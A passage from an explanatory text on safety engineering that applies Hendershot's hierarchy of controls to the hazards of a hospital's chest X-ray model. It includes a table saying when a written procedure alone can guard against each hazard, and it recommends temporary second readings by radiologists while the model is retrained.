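Hendershot recommends that a designer first ask whether a redesign could eliminate the hazard, and then whether it could at least reduce the damage. A procedure should be the only safeguard only if neither is practical, or if one lapse would do little harm. The second condition matters because people are certain to lapse at some point in a year of work. A written rule is enough for dating entries in the decision log, since a missing date is a small problem that a colleague can correct. But if somebody forgets to read an unflagged X-ray, a patient may go untreated, so the software should keep the case open until a radiologist has signed a report.

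The task also has to be one that people can do, unlike the Uber operator's long watch for rare failures. The person doing it needs time, authority and some information from outside the system they are checking. Somebody else has to measure how often the task is actually done, because a procedure that people increasingly skip looks the same on paper as one they follow.

Applied to the hospital's hazards, these tests give different answers:

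| Hazard | Can a procedure carry it alone? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Undated entries in the decision log | Yes | A lapse does little harm and is easy to correct |
| Managers ignore reports of missed cases | Yes, with outside checks | Judging a report takes a person, though software can send reminders |
| A subgroup that nobody has thought of | Yes, for now | Nobody can design against a hazard they haven't identified |
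| Children's X-rays reach the model | No | A date-of-birth check is cheap and works on every image |
| The model misses undrained cases | No | Retraining the model prevents more misses, and radiologists can't catch them all |

The unknown subgroup is the strongest case for procedures. It took a radiologist to notice the problem with drains, and no designed-in safeguard would have checked for it. Once someone has identified such a hazard, though, the hospital should ask Hendershot's questions again and move the protection into the design if it can.

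Until the new design is ready, a procedure may have to be the only safeguard against a serious hazard. CDC considers administrative controls useful in this situation. While the developers retrain the model, the hospital could have a second radiologist read every unflagged image from patients with sudden chest pain or breathlessness. It should set an end date for this arrangement and decide now what to do if the new model is late, such as switching off the old one. Otherwise the arrangement may become permanent, and staff may gradually stop doing the second reading on busy nights.
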